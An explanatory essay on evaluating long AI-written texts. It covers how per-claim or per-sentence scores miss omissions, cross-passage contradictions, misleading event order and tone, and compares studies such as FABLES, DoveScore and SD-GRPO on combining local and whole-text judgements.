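GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did equally well on individual claims, but readers noted omissions in 17 of GPT-4's 26 summaries and 21 of GPT-4 Turbo's. Mixtral did worst on claims but no worse than GPT-4 on omissions. A difference of four summaries could be due to chance, and readers may have noticed omissions they didn't mention. These models are also old. Even so, a developer would have learned little from claim scores about how much each model left out.

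### Faults that involve two passages

Chang and colleagues let annotators link two spans that contributed to the same problem. In one summary, a character conducts the wedding of his brother and Cynthia, who is apparently the brothers' mother. Either statement could be wrong, so an annotator who had to choose one span would be guessing.

Similar faults occur in translation. In an example from Läubli and colleagues, a system translated the name of a Hong Kong festival as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A reader who saw only the second sentence, without the Chinese, could think the name was correct. When professional revisers compared human and machine translations for fluency, they preferred the machine translation for 31.7% of single sentences but only 22.0% of whole documents.

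A paragraph can be false as a whole even when its parts are true and don't contradict each other. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) deals with paragraphs that combine true facts about two people with the same name, and so describe a person who doesn't exist. The paper's metric therefore groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person and checks the whole group against information about a single person.

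### True events in a misleading order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested whether automatic methods notice when a text presents events in a misleading order. The researchers had a language model split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events in each, and had the model write a fluent story in the new order. In their example, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she then goes out with John. If the violence comes last, her evening with John seems to have provoked it. People checked 200 of the altered stories and found that nearly all had the same events but a different meaning.

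The table shows the chance, in per cent, that each method rates a true summary above an altered one, so guessing gives 50.

| Method | What it judges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FactScore | One fact at a time | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | One sentence at a time | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole text | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, the researchers' own | Single facts and the order of events | 65.3 |

FactScore was almost certain to fail this test, because the altered stories contain the same facts as the originals. It is more informative that the same model, GPT-4o mini, did only moderately better when it read the whole text. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and current models may do better.

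DoveScore measures order by the share of event pairs in the right sequence. In the story about Amy, moving the violence to the end reverses two of the three pairs, so the order score is 1/3. The method multiplies the share of true events by this number, which lowers the score without attributing the error to any single event.

### Proportion and tone

In *FABLES*, readers complained that 19% to 46% of summaries, depending on the model, gave something too much emphasis. Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful of the five models, overemphasized the end of the book in at least a fifth of its summaries. Readers also struggled to find quotations to support general claims. One said that an accurate citation for claims about writing style and intent would be the whole book.

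People also disagree more about some of these qualities than about factual problems. In the slop study by Shaib and colleagues, agreement measured by Gwet's AC1 was 0.75 for factual problems, 0.24 for tone and 0.15 for structure. For coherence it was 0.51, just above the level that the researchers consider reliable. Kappa was low for every kind of fault, at 0.18 for factual problems, 0.11 for coherence and 0.01 for tone. The evidence for lower agreement is good for tone and structure but mixed for coherence.

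### Why a sum of local scores falls short

The argument against adding up local scores has four premises:

1. The scorer judges each part without regard to the rest of the output.
2. The total is the sum or average of these scores.
3. A total of this kind ignores the order of the parts, and under a sum each part adds the same amount whatever surrounds it.
4. The quality of an output does depend on the order and combination of its parts.

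If each part is scored separately, the sum of the scores can't match the quality of every output. For example, suppose two paragraphs make the same point. A report is worth 1 point with only one of them, 0 with neither, and still 1 with both, because the second adds nothing. To score the reports with one or neither correctly, each paragraph must get 1, but then the report with both gets 2. Severity weights don't help, since they only change how much a marked fault lowers the score.

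The shuffled stories are good evidence for the fourth premise, and the third follows from the first two. The replies therefore reject one of the first two premises or change what counts as a part.

A scorer that has read the first paragraph can give the second one 0 if it adds nothing. If each sentence earns the amount by which it changes the score of the text so far, as in the toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues, the sum can reproduce any score for the whole text. The difficulty comes from judging parts in isolation, not from adding their scores.

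Chang and colleagues used this approach to automate their evaluation. GPT-4 judged one sentence at a time with the full summary in view, and people confirmed 78.2% of its marks, compared with 79.7% of the human annotators' marks. When GPT-4 annotated the whole summary at once, it asked too many trivial questions. Context also helped in *FABLES*. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 for finding unfaithful claims was 0.26 when it checked claims against passages that readers had quoted as evidence. With the entire book, its F1 rose to 0.39, which is still unreliable.

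However, reading the whole output doesn't always show which part is at fault. If a judge scores each sentence by how much it changes the overall score, a contradiction counts against the second passage even when the first one is wrong. An omission counts against the last sentence, because it only becomes clear when the text ends.

Scoring pairs of passages can catch a contradiction, a repetition or a reversed order. But a report of 200 sentences contains 19,900 pairs of sentences, and some contradictions only show up when three passages are compared. If a report claims that Anna is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl, and Carl is older than Anna, any two of these claims are compatible, but the three can't all be true.

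**With a checklist**, the parts can be requirements instead of pieces of text, so "mentions the fatal bleeding" becomes an item that the drug answer fails. The web applications of Jin and colleagues have requirements such as a panel that opens after a click, which may depend on several pieces of code. Their reward also does more than add up the requirements met. An application with errors in its source code gets 0, one that fails when it runs gets 0.1, and only one that runs gets more than 0.2, with the amount depending on which requirements it meets.

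Whoever writes a checklist has to know what an output should contain. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) offers a general starting point. It sampled 1,000 English and Chinese news articles in which a model had identified omissions, and grouped the omissions into eight types, such as missing background, comparisons, risks and consequences. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) has a model write out the missing fact by comparing an article with its wider context. Once the fact is known, the repair may be small. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that correcting a misleading news headline often depends on restoring omitted context and needs little rewriting.

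In *RCMN* (2026), models that saw only a message and brief context could often predict how readers would interpret it. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when it did so by leaving out information.

The simplest remedy is to add a judgement of the whole, as translation evaluators did when they asked annotators for an overall score after marking errors. An overall score can catch what a detailed score omits. Annotators' marks showed GPT-4's merged summaries to be more coherent than its running summaries, with 89.4% of sentences free of errors against 82.1%. But when the same annotators compared 100 pairs, they preferred the merged summary overall in only 54%, against 44% for the running summary, and some chose the running summary because it was more detailed. An overall judgement therefore adds information that the marks lack, but it also reflects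 the raters' differing priorities.

### When an overall score hides a local fault

Judgements of the whole can also miss faults in the parts. The *FABLES* readers described 32 summaries as well done, but only five summaries in the study had every claim rated faithful. At least 27 of the 32 therefore contained a claim that the reader considered wrong, partly supported or impossible to verify. Training on the praise alone would have reinforced those claims along with the good ones.

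Kim and colleagues, who developed SD-GRPO, measured both errors in one experiment. Their models wrote captions for the parts of scientific figures, and an automatic metric compared the captions with the originals. The table gives the results for the larger model.

| What the training rewarded | Score for all the captions as one text | Average score of the separate captions |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.401 | 0.383 |
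| The whole text | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| Each caption | 0.418 | 0.411 |
| Both, with equal weight | 0.427 | 0.411 |

Rewarding only the whole text left the separate captions weaker. Rewarding each caption fixed that, but the full text scored no better than it did after whole-text training. Combining the two rewards gave the best full-text score without weakening the separate captions. The differences are small, but in comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the combined method's captions also won more often than they lost, by 8.5 percentage points against whole-text training and 17.5 against caption-by-caption training.

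The researchers also tried averaging the caption scores into one reward for the whole text. This did worse than rewarding each caption separately, although both methods used the same scores. A text can have a good average score despite a weak caption, so the learner needs the separate scores as well as the judgement of the whole.
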